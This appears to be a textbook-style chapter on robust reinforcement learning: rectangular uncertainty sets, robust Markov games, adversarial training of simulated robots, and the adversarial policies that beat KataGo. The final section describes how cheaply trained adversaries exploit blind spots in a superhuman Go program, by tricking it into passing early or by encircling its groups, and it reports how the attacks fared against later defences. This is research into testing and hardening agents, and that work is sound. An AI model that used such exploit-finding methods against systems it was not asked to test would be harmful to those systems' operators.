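A designer may prefer to list a few types of co-player, such as a thief who always uses the north door and a thief who always uses the south door. Over two nights this list is not rectangular. The thief's choice on the first night determines his choice on the second, so nature's choices in different states are not independent. The smallest rectangular set that contains both thieves also contains two more who change doors after the first night. Over ten nights, the smallest such set contains 1,024 sequences of doors.

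### Two nights with the guard

Suppose the guard finds out after the first night which door the thief tried, whether or not he got in. If the thief may switch doors, the robust Bellman equation gives 0.75 for the second night, whatever happened on the first. The first night adds another 0.75, for a worst-case total of 1.5. The guard watches north with probability 3/4 on both nights, regardless of what it learned after the first.

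If the thief always uses the same door, the guard learns which one from a single sighting, waits there on the second night and loses nothing. Only the first night is uncertain, so the worst-case loss is 0.75. A guard who solves the rectangular model when the thief's door is fixed will lose twice as much as necessary.

| Guard's plan | Worst case if the thief keeps to one door | Worst case if he may switch |
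|---|---|---|
| North with probability 3/4 on both nights | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| North with probability 3/4, then the door the thief tried | 0.75 | 3.75 |

The rectangular model treats a fixed environment as if it could act strategically. This is too cautious when the unknown is the friction of a floor or the reliability of a lock, which won't change because a robot has measured it. Treating a real thief as fixed leads to larger losses. The plan that relies on his habits loses up to 3.75, because a thief seen at the south door can go north the next night and take 3.

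The difference between 0.75 and 1.5 also depends on which thieves are on the list. If a thief goes north on a random 25% of nights, the guard loses 0.75 a night even if she knows his habit perfectly. Adding him to the two fixed thieves brings the worst case over two nights back to 1.5, although none of the three ever changes his behaviour. Identifying a fixed co-player helps the guard only if that co-player's behaviour can be exploited.

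A designer who knows that habits persist can often build this into a rectangular model, because the state already records the last door. Suppose the thief chooses freely on the first night and returns to the same door with a probability of at least 90%. The ambiguity set then contains north shares from 90% to 100% in the state "came north last night" and from 0% to 10% in the state "came south last night". Nature can still choose separately in each state. On the second night the guard waits at the thief's last door and expects to lose at most 0.1 after a north visit or 0.3 after a south visit. On the first night the guard should watch north with probability 0.7, which gives a worst-case total of 1.0. If the thief is certain to return, the worst-case total is 0.75. Whether a problem is rectangular therefore depends partly on what the designer includes in the state. If one sighting can't identify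 the thief's type, the state has to include a longer history, which makes the model larger.

### Static and time-varying nature

So far, nature has chosen its transition probabilities once, before play begins, which is called static uncertainty. Under time-varying uncertainty, nature may choose again at every step and may base each choice on the full history of play.

For closed, convex, state-rectangular sets, the worst time-varying nature does no more damage than the worst static one. Once the agent's stationary policy is fixed, nature faces a decision process, and by Blackwell's theorem it has an optimal policy that ignores history.

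The distinction matters for other sets. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, and nature decides which is which. If nature decides once, the agent can choose at random the first time and then repeat the action or switch, depending on the result. With $\gamma=0.9$, this guarantees 4.29, whereas the best stationary policy guarantees 2.37. If nature can decide again at every visit, the agent can't learn anything useful, and no policy guarantees more than 2.37. This set is state-rectangular, since all the uncertainty is in one state, but it isn't convex. If it were made convex, nature could also make each action succeed half the time, and the benefit of learning would disappear, as it does for the guard when the 25% thief is added to the list.

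If nature sees the current state and can choose again each time, a non-rectangular set gives the agent the same value as the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Nature can use one member of the set in one state and a different member in the next, so links between states have no effect. The two fixed thieves, for example, become equivalent to one thief who can switch. The robust Bellman equation also ignores these links because it treats each state separately. An algorithm that applies it to a list of fixed types therefore solves the harder problem, in which nature can switch types, without warning the user. The resulting guarantee is valid but may be far from the best one.

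Nature might also have to choose before it sees the current state, as when a rival commits to the day's plan in the morning. The links between states then remain, but nature can still do a lot of damage by changing its plan over time. In an example with two states, the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever the state stays the same. Nature can choose the first state, the second, or either at random as the next state, but it must use the same rule whatever the current state is. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a start in the first state, the worst fixed rule leaves the agent with 4.99 out of a possible 10. Alternating between always choosing the second state and always choosing the first leaves the agent with 0. Grand-Clément shows that nature's task resembles a partially observable decision process, in which it acts on its belief about the current state. The agent may also have to vary its policy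 over time. In another example, the best stationary policy guarantees 0.3, while a policy that changes after the first step guarantees 0.3125.

### Why sets without rectangularity are hard

With static uncertainty, the agent can benefit when nature's choices in different states are linked. Grand-Clément gives a one-step example with two possible starting states, where nature chooses a single $p$ between 0 and 1 for both. In the first state, the agent's best action gives a reward of $1-p$. In the second, a safe action gives 0 and a risky one gives $2p-1$. An agent certain to start in the second state should play safe, since nature would respond to the risky action with $p=0$. If the two states are equally likely, however, playing safe guarantees only 0, because nature can set $p=1$. Taking the risky action half the time guarantees an average of 0.25, because any change in $p$ shifts the expected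 rewards in the two states by equal and opposite amounts.

The right action in the second state therefore depends on the chance that the process started in a different state. No single policy is optimal for every starting distribution, and the problem can't be solved one state at a time. Grand-Clément proves that if, for every choice of rewards and discount factor, a closed, convex set has a policy that is optimal from every starting distribution, then the set must be state-rectangular. Other sets may still be easy to handle for particular reward functions.

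Even finding the worst case for a given policy can be intractable. One proof uses a map of $n$ towns connected by one-way roads. The agent has no decisions to make and earns 1 each time a traveller is in the home town. Nature chooses the probability of each road, and for every town the probabilities of the outgoing roads must add up to one, as must those of the incoming roads. The condition on incoming roads links the choices in different towns, so the uncertainty set isn't rectangular. It also means that the average time between visits home can't exceed $n$ steps. The discounted return is lowest when every gap is exactly $n$, which is possible only if there is a route that visits every town once and returns home. The worst-case return is $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ if such a route exists and higher otherwise. An algorithm that computes the worst case would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle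 problem of deciding whether there is such a route, and no known algorithm does that quickly on all maps.

The problem can be hard even when the list of opponents is short. Grand-Clément notes that finding the best guarantee against just two possible sets of transition probabilities is also NP-hard in general. The guard's two fixed thieves were easy to handle because one night was enough to tell them apart. When types take longer to distinguish, the agent has to decide how much effort to put into identifying its opponent while still protecting itself against each type.

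### What the model secures against a strategic co-player

As in a single encounter, the guarantee holds against any response if nature sees what the co-player would see and the ambiguity set contains everything the co-player could do, in this case in each state. It also covers a co-player who remembers the whole episode and changes plans halfway through, for the same reason that a time-varying nature does no more damage than a stationary one.

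Designers often build the set from data, with an interval around each estimated probability. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the true transition probabilities, the robust policy has at least a 95% chance of achieving its guaranteed return. But this guarantee applies only to the process that generated the data. Rectangularity lets the thief vary the north share from night to night within the guard's range, but a thief who responds to the policy can still leave that range.

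The model also doesn't describe a co-player with aims of its own, such as the agent in the inspection game, who shirks for its own benefit rather than to hurt the principal. Grand-Clément also discusses optimistic decision processes, in which nature picks the transition probabilities that are best for the decision-maker. In the stag hunt, an optimistic hunter goes for the stag and a robust one for the hare, both without considering what the other hunter wants.

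A co-player that remembers earlier episodes causes a different problem, because optimising a policy for robustness in one episode does not account for how it affects the co-player's behaviour in the next. Defecting is the robust choice in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but it does badly over many rounds with tit-for-tat.

Treating all the rounds as one long episode doesn't solve this if nature can still do anything, because the worst co-player defects throughout, so the designer has to rule that co-player out. If the state records the agent's last move, the uncertainty set can require the co-player to cooperate at least 90% of the time after the agent has cooperated. Once the agent has cooperated, continuing to do so then guarantees it at least 2.7 per round on average. This improvement comes entirely from an assumption about how the co-player responds, which the designer can't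 get from single-round rewards and transition data.

### Robust Markov games

A designer may be unsure about the environment and also face other players with aims of their own. A robust Markov game keeps these two sources of uncertainty apart. Every player has a policy and a reward function, as in an ordinary Markov game, and the transition probabilities lie in a set $\mathcal{P}$. Player $i$ evaluates a combination of policies by its worst result over that set:

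$$V_i^{\mathrm{rob}}(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i};P).$$

In a robust Nash equilibrium, no player can raise its worst-case value by changing only its own policy. Nature is assumed to act against each player, but the players act against one another only if their rewards give them reason to. In the stag hunt, for example, two hunters who are unsure about the weather can prepare for a storm and still expect each other to hunt the stag.

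Each player plans for their own worst case, and the two worst cases can differ. Suppose the south door has an alarm that saves the goods with an unknown probability between 0 and 50%. The guard's worst case is that the alarm never works, while the thief's is that it works half the time, so he values an unguarded south door at 0.5 instead of 1. In the robust equilibrium, the guard makes the thief indifferent between the doors by watching north with probability 6/7, since $3\times\tfrac17=0.5\times\tfrac67$. The thief goes north 25% of the time, as before.

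The guard expects to lose at most 0.75 in this equilibrium, but only if the thief is as cautious as the equilibrium predicts. A thief who has learned that the alarm is broken will go south every night and take 0.86. The guard could have limited the loss to 0.75 against this thief too by keeping to the old probability of 3/4, which is the maximin policy against the worst case for both the thief and the alarm. The equilibrium and maximin policies differ because the players' worst-case payoffs no longer add up to zero, even though their real payoffs are exactly opposed.

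### Sets that depend on the players' policies

The uncertainty set in a robust Markov game stays the same whatever the players do. Another approach centres each player's set on what the other players are expected to do. Player $i$ averages the transition probabilities over the policies $\pi_{-i}$, as in the reduction to a single-agent problem, and then allows for every distribution within some distance of that average. This set covers both errors about the environment and small departures by the co-players from their expected policies. The strategically robust equilibrium of Lanzetti and colleagues is the one-step version, in which all the uncertainty is about the co-players' behaviour.

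Like that equilibrium, such sets don't protect player $i$ against a full response to its own policy. For that, the set has to depend on $\pi_i$ too. The designer then chooses

$$\max_{\pi_i}\;\min_{\sigma\in\mathcal{U}(\pi_i)}V_i(\pi_i,\sigma),$$

where $\mathcal{U}(\pi_i)$ contains every response that the designer considers possible to that particular policy. If the set always contains the true response $R(\pi_i)$, the guarantee holds, and it can be much better than one that allows for every behaviour.

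In the inspection game, the principal can use partial knowledge of the agent's payoffs to guarantee more than the maximin policy does. Suppose the principal knows that the agent gets 5 for working and between 8 and 12.5 for shirking undetected. An agent at the top of this range shirks unless the principal inspects at least 60% of the time, so at 61% the only response in the set is to work. This guarantees the principal 1.95, compared with −5 from the maximin policy of inspecting every time.

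This approach loses much of what makes robust decision processes easy to solve. Suppose a thief in an entrance hall chooses a corridor based on where the guard will be later. The thief's response in one state then depends on the guard's policy in another, so the possible responses no longer form a separate set for each state, and the robust Bellman equation doesn't apply. The designer also needs to know the range of possible responses, which is harder to estimate than a range of past behaviour. If shirking undetected is in fact worth 15 to the agent, the agent will shirk at an inspection rate of 61%, and the principal will get −6.95.

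## Training against a learned adversary

A designer who can't write down the responses to prepare for can train an opponent to search for them. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) did this for simulated robots. A robot that learns to walk in a simulator may fall over in the real world because the floor is more slippery or its body is heavier than in the simulation. Nobody can list every such difference in advance, but many affect the robot like an extra force. Unexpected friction, for example, acts like a push against the direction of motion. Pinto and colleagues therefore added a second learner, the adversary, which pushes the robot during training and is rewarded only when the robot does badly.

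### How the two learners train

Let $\Sigma$ contain every adversary policy whose pushes stay within a fixed limit. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\sigma\in\Sigma}\;V(\pi,\sigma).$$

The agent and the adversary both observe the state, act at the same moment and receive opposite rewards, so they play a zero-sum Markov game. Pinto and colleagues look for a solution in four steps:

1. Give each player a random neural network as its starting policy.
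2. Train the agent for several rounds while the adversary's policy stays fixed.
3. Train the adversary for several rounds while the agent's policy stays fixed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policies settle.

In steps 2 and 3 the learner faces a fixed co-player, so any single-agent algorithm works. The designer chooses where the adversary can push and how hard. A force limit of zero gives ordinary training, and if the limit is too high, the agent always fails and learns nothing. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the adversary pushes on the foot. In the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the adversary learned to push the upright pole in the cart's direction of travel, forcing the cart to speed up even more to keep the pole from falling.

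Pinto and colleagues trained 50 agents per task with this method and 50 without an adversary. When nothing disturbed the robots, the best adversarially trained agent scored 5,444 on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, compared with 5,093 for the best ordinary one. On Walker, another two-legged robot, the scores were 5,854 and 5,418. On Hopper and a swimming robot, the ordinary agents were about 1% better. The adversarially trained agents coped better with changes in mass and friction. Pinto and colleagues also froze each agent and trained a new adversary against it. The adversarially trained agents did better in this test too, which Pinto and colleagues attribute to the agents' earlier training with similar adversaries.

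### Interfering with the agent's actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere with the agent's actions instead of pushing its body. In the probabilistic version, the adversary takes over completely with probability $\alpha$ at each step. In the noisy version, the agent chooses $a$, the adversary chooses $\bar a$, and the robot carries out the blend

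$$(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\bar a.$$

Tessler and colleagues compare the first to sudden shoves and the second to a constant force, such as extra weight.

Tessler and colleagues prove that the probabilistic version always has a deterministic optimal policy, while the noisy version may require a random one. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1, the reward is the distance of the executed action from zero, and $\alpha=0.1$. In the probabilistic version, an agent that always chooses 1 gets at least 0.9 on average, since the adversary can set the action to zero only with probability 0.1. In the noisy version, the adversary can answer 1 with −1, which reduces the executed action, and so the reward, to 0.8. An agent that chooses 1 or −1 with equal probability gets 0.9 on average whatever the adversary does, because any push that lowers the reward for one choice raises it equally for the other.

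They also prove that alternating updates, in which the agent finds an exact best response before each adversary update, converge to the optimal value in the probabilistic version. This version is a robust Markov decision process with a rectangular uncertainty set. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) adds an algorithm that learns from episodes of play and whose regret grows at the best possible rate, up to constant factors.

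With neural networks, neither player computes an exact best response, so Tessler and colleagues say their method should be "seen as a heuristic". Both versions of the method use deterministic networks, even though the noisy version may need randomness. On most robots, both versions did better than ordinary training, even without interference. But the noisy version was sensitive to small changes in its settings, and the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training at balancing a pole, perhaps because the adversary was too strong. Training the adversary more than the agent also made the results worse, although in theory the order of optimisation doesn't matter in the probabilistic version.

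### Wind from the north or the south

If training solved the maximin problem exactly, the agent's guarantee would hold against every adversary in $\Sigma$, including one that had studied the agent. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives an example of why training with a single adversary may not achieve this. A robot is learning to walk east while an adversary controls a wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and this lean can topple it when the wind stops or blows from the south.

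Suppose the robot can't sense the wind before it commits to a way of walking, and earns the following amounts.

| | Wind from the north | Wind from the south |
|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 10 | 0 |
| Lean south | 0 | 10 |
| Walk carefully | 7 | 7 |

Walking carefully is the maximin policy and guarantees 7, but alternating training with one adversary never finds it if each player always learns a best response. The robot keeps switching from one side to the other, like the guard who retrained on last week's log. Walking carefully is a best response only when each wind has a probability between 30% and 70%, so the robot has to train against a mixture of winds to learn it.

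Making the adversary random at every step doesn't solve this. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that if the adversary's gusts vary little, the robot can counter the usual gust, and if they vary a lot, the robot learns that they cancel out. Neither prepares the robot for a strong wind that keeps blowing from one side. For that, the adversary would have to choose a direction at random and keep it, which the usual network policies can't do.

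Learning by small gradient steps can leave an adversary stuck on a push that no small change would improve, even if a very different push would do far more damage. It can also move the players away from an equilibrium. Suppose the agent picks a number $x$, the adversary picks $y$, and the agent's payoff is $xy$. The equilibrium is at $x=y=0$. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, their distance from the equilibrium grows about 145-fold over 1,000 steps. Robot tasks are much less regular than this example. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that robust adversarial training can be unstable even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, one of the simplest settings in control theory.

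### Populations of adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues' remedy is to train the agent against several adversaries. Each starts from a different random network, and the program picks one at random for each episode. If the robot learns to cancel a north wind, one of the others can profit by blowing from the south. With $n$ adversaries, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n\in\Sigma}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}V(\pi,\sigma_i).$$

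This objective has the same solutions as the one with a single adversary. For any $\pi$, each adversary can minimise its own term separately, so the average is lowest when every $\sigma_i$ is a worst case for $\pi$. A larger population can therefore improve only the policy that training finds. In the wind example, training stays at careful walking if the population has one adversary for each direction, because the robot does better by walking carefully than by leaning, and neither adversary gains by switching direction.

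In their experiments, the adversary could add up to 0.25 to each of the agent's actions, which ranged from −1 to 1. To test whether the agents had learned to handle only their own training partners, they first paired each agent with adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained with one adversary did well against their own but very badly against the others, while agents trained with three did well against nearly all of them. The swapped adversaries had learned to attack other agents, so this test gives only a lower bound on exploitability, which was already high for agents trained with a single adversary.

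They then removed the adversaries and changed the robots' bodies and floors. They chose training settings for every method using tuning tests that scaled the torso's mass and the friction of every part. In eight held-out tests per robot, they gave some parts high friction and others low friction. For comparison, they trained agents with randomised dynamics, a form of domain randomisation, drawing masses and frictions from the same ranges as in the tuning tests. The table shows average scores over ten training runs. Ant is a four-legged robot.

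| Robot and tests | No adversary | Randomised dynamics | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, tuning | 1,182 | 2,662 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 |
| Hopper, held out | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah, tuning | 5,659 | 3,864 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 |
| Half-Cheetah, held out | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant, tuning | 6,336 | 6,743 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 |
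| Ant, held out | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

A single adversary made little difference in the tuning tests and slightly lowered the scores on two of the three robots. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that Pinto and colleagues got better results because they chose by hand where the adversary could push. Populations of adversaries helped a lot on Hopper and somewhat on Half-Cheetah. On Ant, they were at most about 2% better than a single adversary, and five adversaries did no better than one in the held-out tests.

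On Hopper, agents trained with three adversaries and agents trained with randomised dynamics had nearly equal average scores, but the scores of the first group varied much more across the eight held-out tests. Agents trained with three adversaries scored between 2,080 and 2,240 in five tests and about 600 in the other three, hardly more than agents with no robustness training. Agents trained with randomised dynamics scored between 1,560 and 1,710 in every test, so a designer who cares about the worst case should prefer randomised dynamics.

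On Half-Cheetah, agents trained with randomised dynamics did well at low friction but badly elsewhere, so they scored lower than ordinary agents even in the conditions they had trained in. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, randomised dynamics became the most robust method. Training against a population of adversaries was less sensitive to the choice of range.

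On Hopper, held-out scores rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then began to fall, possibly because each adversary gets less training when the total amount of training is fixed. Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theory of why populations help. They ask whether a single adversary with its own source of randomness, such as a coin toss at the start of each episode, might work as well as a population.

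### Disturbances that persist

A real wind tends to keep blowing the same way. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, study adversaries with this property. Such an adversary may change the robot's sensor readings or actions by at most $\epsilon$, and its interference $p_t$ at one step must be close to its interference at the next:

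$$\|p_t\|\le\epsilon,\qquad \|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\bar\epsilon.$$

They usually set $\bar\epsilon$ to one fifth of $\epsilon$, so an adversary pushing as hard as it can in one direction needs ten steps to push equally hard in the opposite direction.

The second condition only removes options from the attacker, so adding it can't make the strongest possible attack more damaging. Yet when Liang and colleagues attacked agents trained with WocaR-PPO, an earlier robust method, relaxing the second condition made the trained attacks less effective. The less restricted attackers could have used the same persistent attacks, but training didn't find them, so tests with these attackers overstated the agents' robustness.

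Their own method, GRAD, keeps a population of policies for each player. In each round, it computes an equilibrium between the two populations, trains a new policy for each player against the other's equilibrium mixture, and adds both to the populations. Suppose the guard and the thief both start with only "south". The thief's best response is "north", which is added to its population. In the new equilibrium the thief always goes north, so the guard's population gains "north" too. The next equilibrium is the correct one, in which the guard watches north three quarters of the time. GRAD computes how often to use each adversary, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues sample them all equally often. Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD converges to an approximate equilibrium when episodes have a fixed length and there are finitely many actions. The proof doesn't cover the robots in their experiments,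 which have continuous actions, and this type of algorithm can take exponentially long in some games.

GRAD was tested on five simulated robots, with new attackers trained from scratch against each finished agent. When persistent attacks distorted the sensor readings, GRAD scored on average 45% higher than the strongest alternative. When attacks altered the actions of Humanoid, a human-shaped robot, GRAD led by 40% under persistent attacks and 17% under ordinary ones. The 17% is more informative about general robustness, because GRAD had trained with persistent attackers, which gave it an advantage in the other test. *TCRL* (2026) uses the same kind of persistent attack in tasks where the agent must also respect safety constraints, but lets the limit on changes vary from step to step.

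### Holding the adversary back

Much recent work tries to stabilise training by weakening the adversary. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) gives both players a bonus for acting randomly, which makes the optimisation problem easier. As *UACER* (2025) explains in its survey of the field, the size of this bonus also controls how rational the adversary is, so designers can start with an erratic adversary and gradually make it more competent. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the strength of each attack according to how critical the current state is, so that the agent can still complete the task. Its agents were robust to a wider range of attack strengths than agents trained against attacks of a fixed strength.

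Wu and colleagues found that an unrestrained adversary often knocks a walking robot down so early that the robot learns little about walking. Their method, RACER, reduces the adversary's reward for pushing when the robot is already unstable. To test the trained agents, they froze them and trained new adversaries against them. On a running task for a two-legged robot, RACER averaged 300 and the original method of Pinto and colleagues averaged 258, with standard deviations of about 50 over five training runs. On a standing task for Hopper, they averaged 190 and 153, but RACER's standard deviation was 191, so the difference could easily be due to chance. An ordinary agent scored 261 on the running task, but Wu and colleagues tested it without an adversary, so these results can't show whether adversarial training helped against new adversaries at all.

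In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) have the adversary maximise the ratio of the agent's accumulated cost to the accumulated square of its own force. Doubling its force throughout quadruples the denominator, so the ratio rises only if the agent's cost more than quadruples. Lee and Lee trained 20 agents with each of seven methods to balance a pendulum on a cart. When the pendulum had two links, agents trained with their method had much lower costs than the others. Under a constant sideways force of 4 units, these agents fell in 8% of episodes, while agents trained by the other methods in the main comparison fell in at least 54%. At 6 units, more than any adversary could use in training, agents trained with Lee and Lee's method fell in 78%. With a single-link pendulum, the method of Pinto and colleagues and plain training both did better than Lee and Lee's method under the largest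 force.

Lee and Lee also trained agents with a new random force at every step. On the two-link pendulum, these agents outperformed those trained with Pinto and colleagues' method at forces of up to 2 units and for most combinations of link masses. Training against a learned adversary therefore doesn't always work better than training with random noise. But agents trained against Lee and Lee's restrained adversary outperformed those trained with the random force under every constant force they tried, so a learned adversary can help if it doesn't overwhelm the agent. Lee and Lee give no formal guarantee and note that constant forces don't test the worst case.

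### Disturbances or opponents

The evidence that these methods protect against physical disturbances is reasonably good but uneven. They often help with unfamiliar masses, frictions and forces, but the gain varies greatly between robots, and training with random forces or randomised dynamics sometimes works as well or better. Even a perfect solution to the training objective wouldn't guarantee these gains. Vinitsky and colleagues note that an adversary that can only add to the agent's actions can't reproduce many changes in mass and friction. An agent that copes with those changes is generalising beyond $\Sigma$.

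There is less evidence of strategic robustness. Tests that train new adversaries against frozen agents measure it, and the methods of Pinto and colleagues and of Liang and colleagues improved the results. But the new adversaries interfered in much the same ways as the ones in training, and they may have missed the best attacks. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more demanding test, with a large and varied population of attackers that adapt to each agent. Its training method limits the estimated gap between normal and worst-case performance, and it gets its best results by adjusting the strength of that limit during training. More varied attackers make the test less likely to miss a weakness, but they can still use only the kinds of attack the researchers allowed for.

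Defenders of adversarial training can reply that it was never meant to prepare robots for intelligent opponents. Pinto and colleagues set out to handle modelling errors and differences between training and test conditions, and they compare their adversary to methods that select hard training examples. For that purpose, the adversary only has to produce disturbances from which the robot learns something useful, even if they aren't the worst possible ones. It therefore makes sense to hold the adversary back when the robot is about to fall.

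This is a fair defence of the method for training robots to handle rough conditions. It also limits what designers can conclude about a robot that will face someone who wants it to fail. An opponent may wait to push until the robot is losing its balance, which is when RACER's adversary has learned to ease off.

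## What newly trained opponents do to finished agents

An opponent who wants an agent to fail will look for weaknesses left by the agent's training. To estimate how much such an opponent would gain, researchers can train a new opponent against a frozen copy of the finished agent. This gives a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

In Go, a perfect player who takes each colour equally often wins at least half of its games. If a new opponent beats a frozen agent in 97% of games, the agent's worst-case win rate is at least 47 percentage points below what perfect play would guarantee. This bound alone isn't very informative, because nobody plays Go perfectly and a stronger program will beat any given agent most of the time. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore looked for opponents that take much less compute to train than the agent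 and that lose to players whom the agent beats easily. Such an opponent can't be winning through general skill. Even a 40% win rate, which puts no bound on exploitability, would show a serious weakness in the agent, because amateurs beat the same opponent.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence that an agent is robust than a successful attack is that it's exploitable. Suppose researchers test the guard who always watches the south door, and the thief they train starts by going south and never tries north. He takes nothing, although the guard's exploitability is 2.25. An attack can also fail because training was too short or the opponent's network can't represent the winning strategy. In the Go experiments, several attacks failed against agents that other opponents could beat.

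### A Go program that loses to a weak player

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time of the attack, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, and at 4,096 visits per move KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Earlier researchers had attacked simulated humanoid robots that performed below human level, so the robots might have lost because they weren't very skilled. Researchers could use KataGo to test whether a highly skilled agent is also robust.

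Wang and colleagues started their adversary from a random network and trained it against frozen copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose almost every game against the full program, so it first played earlier, weaker versions and then the latest one with increasing amounts of search.

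Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the adversary won 99.9% of games by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

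Repeating the attack on the patched program revealed another weakness. The second adversary builds a group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo's network doesn't detect the danger to the ring. For most of the game, it typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply just one move before the adversary captures the ring.

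Training this adversary took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most games. The adversary won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, where a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. With so few games, the 72% figure is compatible with a true win rate of about 58% to 84%.

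Yet the adversary is a poor Go player. *Human games*, a page of records from the project, includes two games in which Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary was at some disadvantage because it used KataGo's network to predict Wang's moves, but the team doubts that a better model of him would have changed the result. The results form a cycle in which KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. This is compatible with Czarnecki and colleagues' finding that cycles shrink among strong players, because the adversary is not a strong player.

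### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from hand-made positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, KataGo won 94% of games against the original adversary even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a page from the project. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved network, using about half the computing of the original attack. The retrained adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the ring.

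Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) retested this defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, using networks with more than twice as much training on such positions. They also tried two defences of their own.

One defense was to automate the cycle of attack and repair. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary until it stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. During its training, KataGo played 18% of its games against the frozen adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. After the nine rounds, they trained a new adversary that had never played against the intermediate versions.

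The other defence was to replace the type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. The other programs that lose to the ring attack probably do too. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With 32,768 visits per move, it reached top human level and won two of three games against professionals.

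New adversaries beat all three defences, at least at some search budgets.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
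| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work, and the other figures from the paper.

The gift attack is the only new one that doesn't use a ring. Tseng and colleagues found it by starting from an early adversary that hadn't yet learned the ring attack. The adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and the rule against repeating an earlier board then stops KataGo from recapturing. The attack took 6% as much computing as KataGo's training. It worked at 512 visits, well above the 64 at which the network is already superhuman, but it worked less well against deeper search.

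In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to the training data, but the May 2024 network lost more often at 65,536 visits than the December one. The two networks faced different adversaries, neither of which is likely to be a best response, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra training made KataGo weaker.

The vision transformer lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits even to the original adversary, which was never trained against it, so convolutional networks can't fully explain the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, in which a program plays only against an opponent with the same blind spots.

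### What the defences gained

In the nine-round experiment, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to defend against known attacks. It won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained on, and it also did well against all the earlier adversaries.

The defences also made new attacks harder, especially against deep search. The undefended KataGo lost 82% of games at a million visits, while the version that had been through nine rounds lost 42% with about one fifteenth of that search. The ninth adversary had used 26% as much compute as that version, compared with 14% for the original attack, and the fresh adversary used less than 5%. At 256 visits, the fresh adversary's win rate passed 60% sooner than the original adversary's had against the undefended program. But its progress stalled at 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary's success had carried over rapidly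 to higher search budgets.

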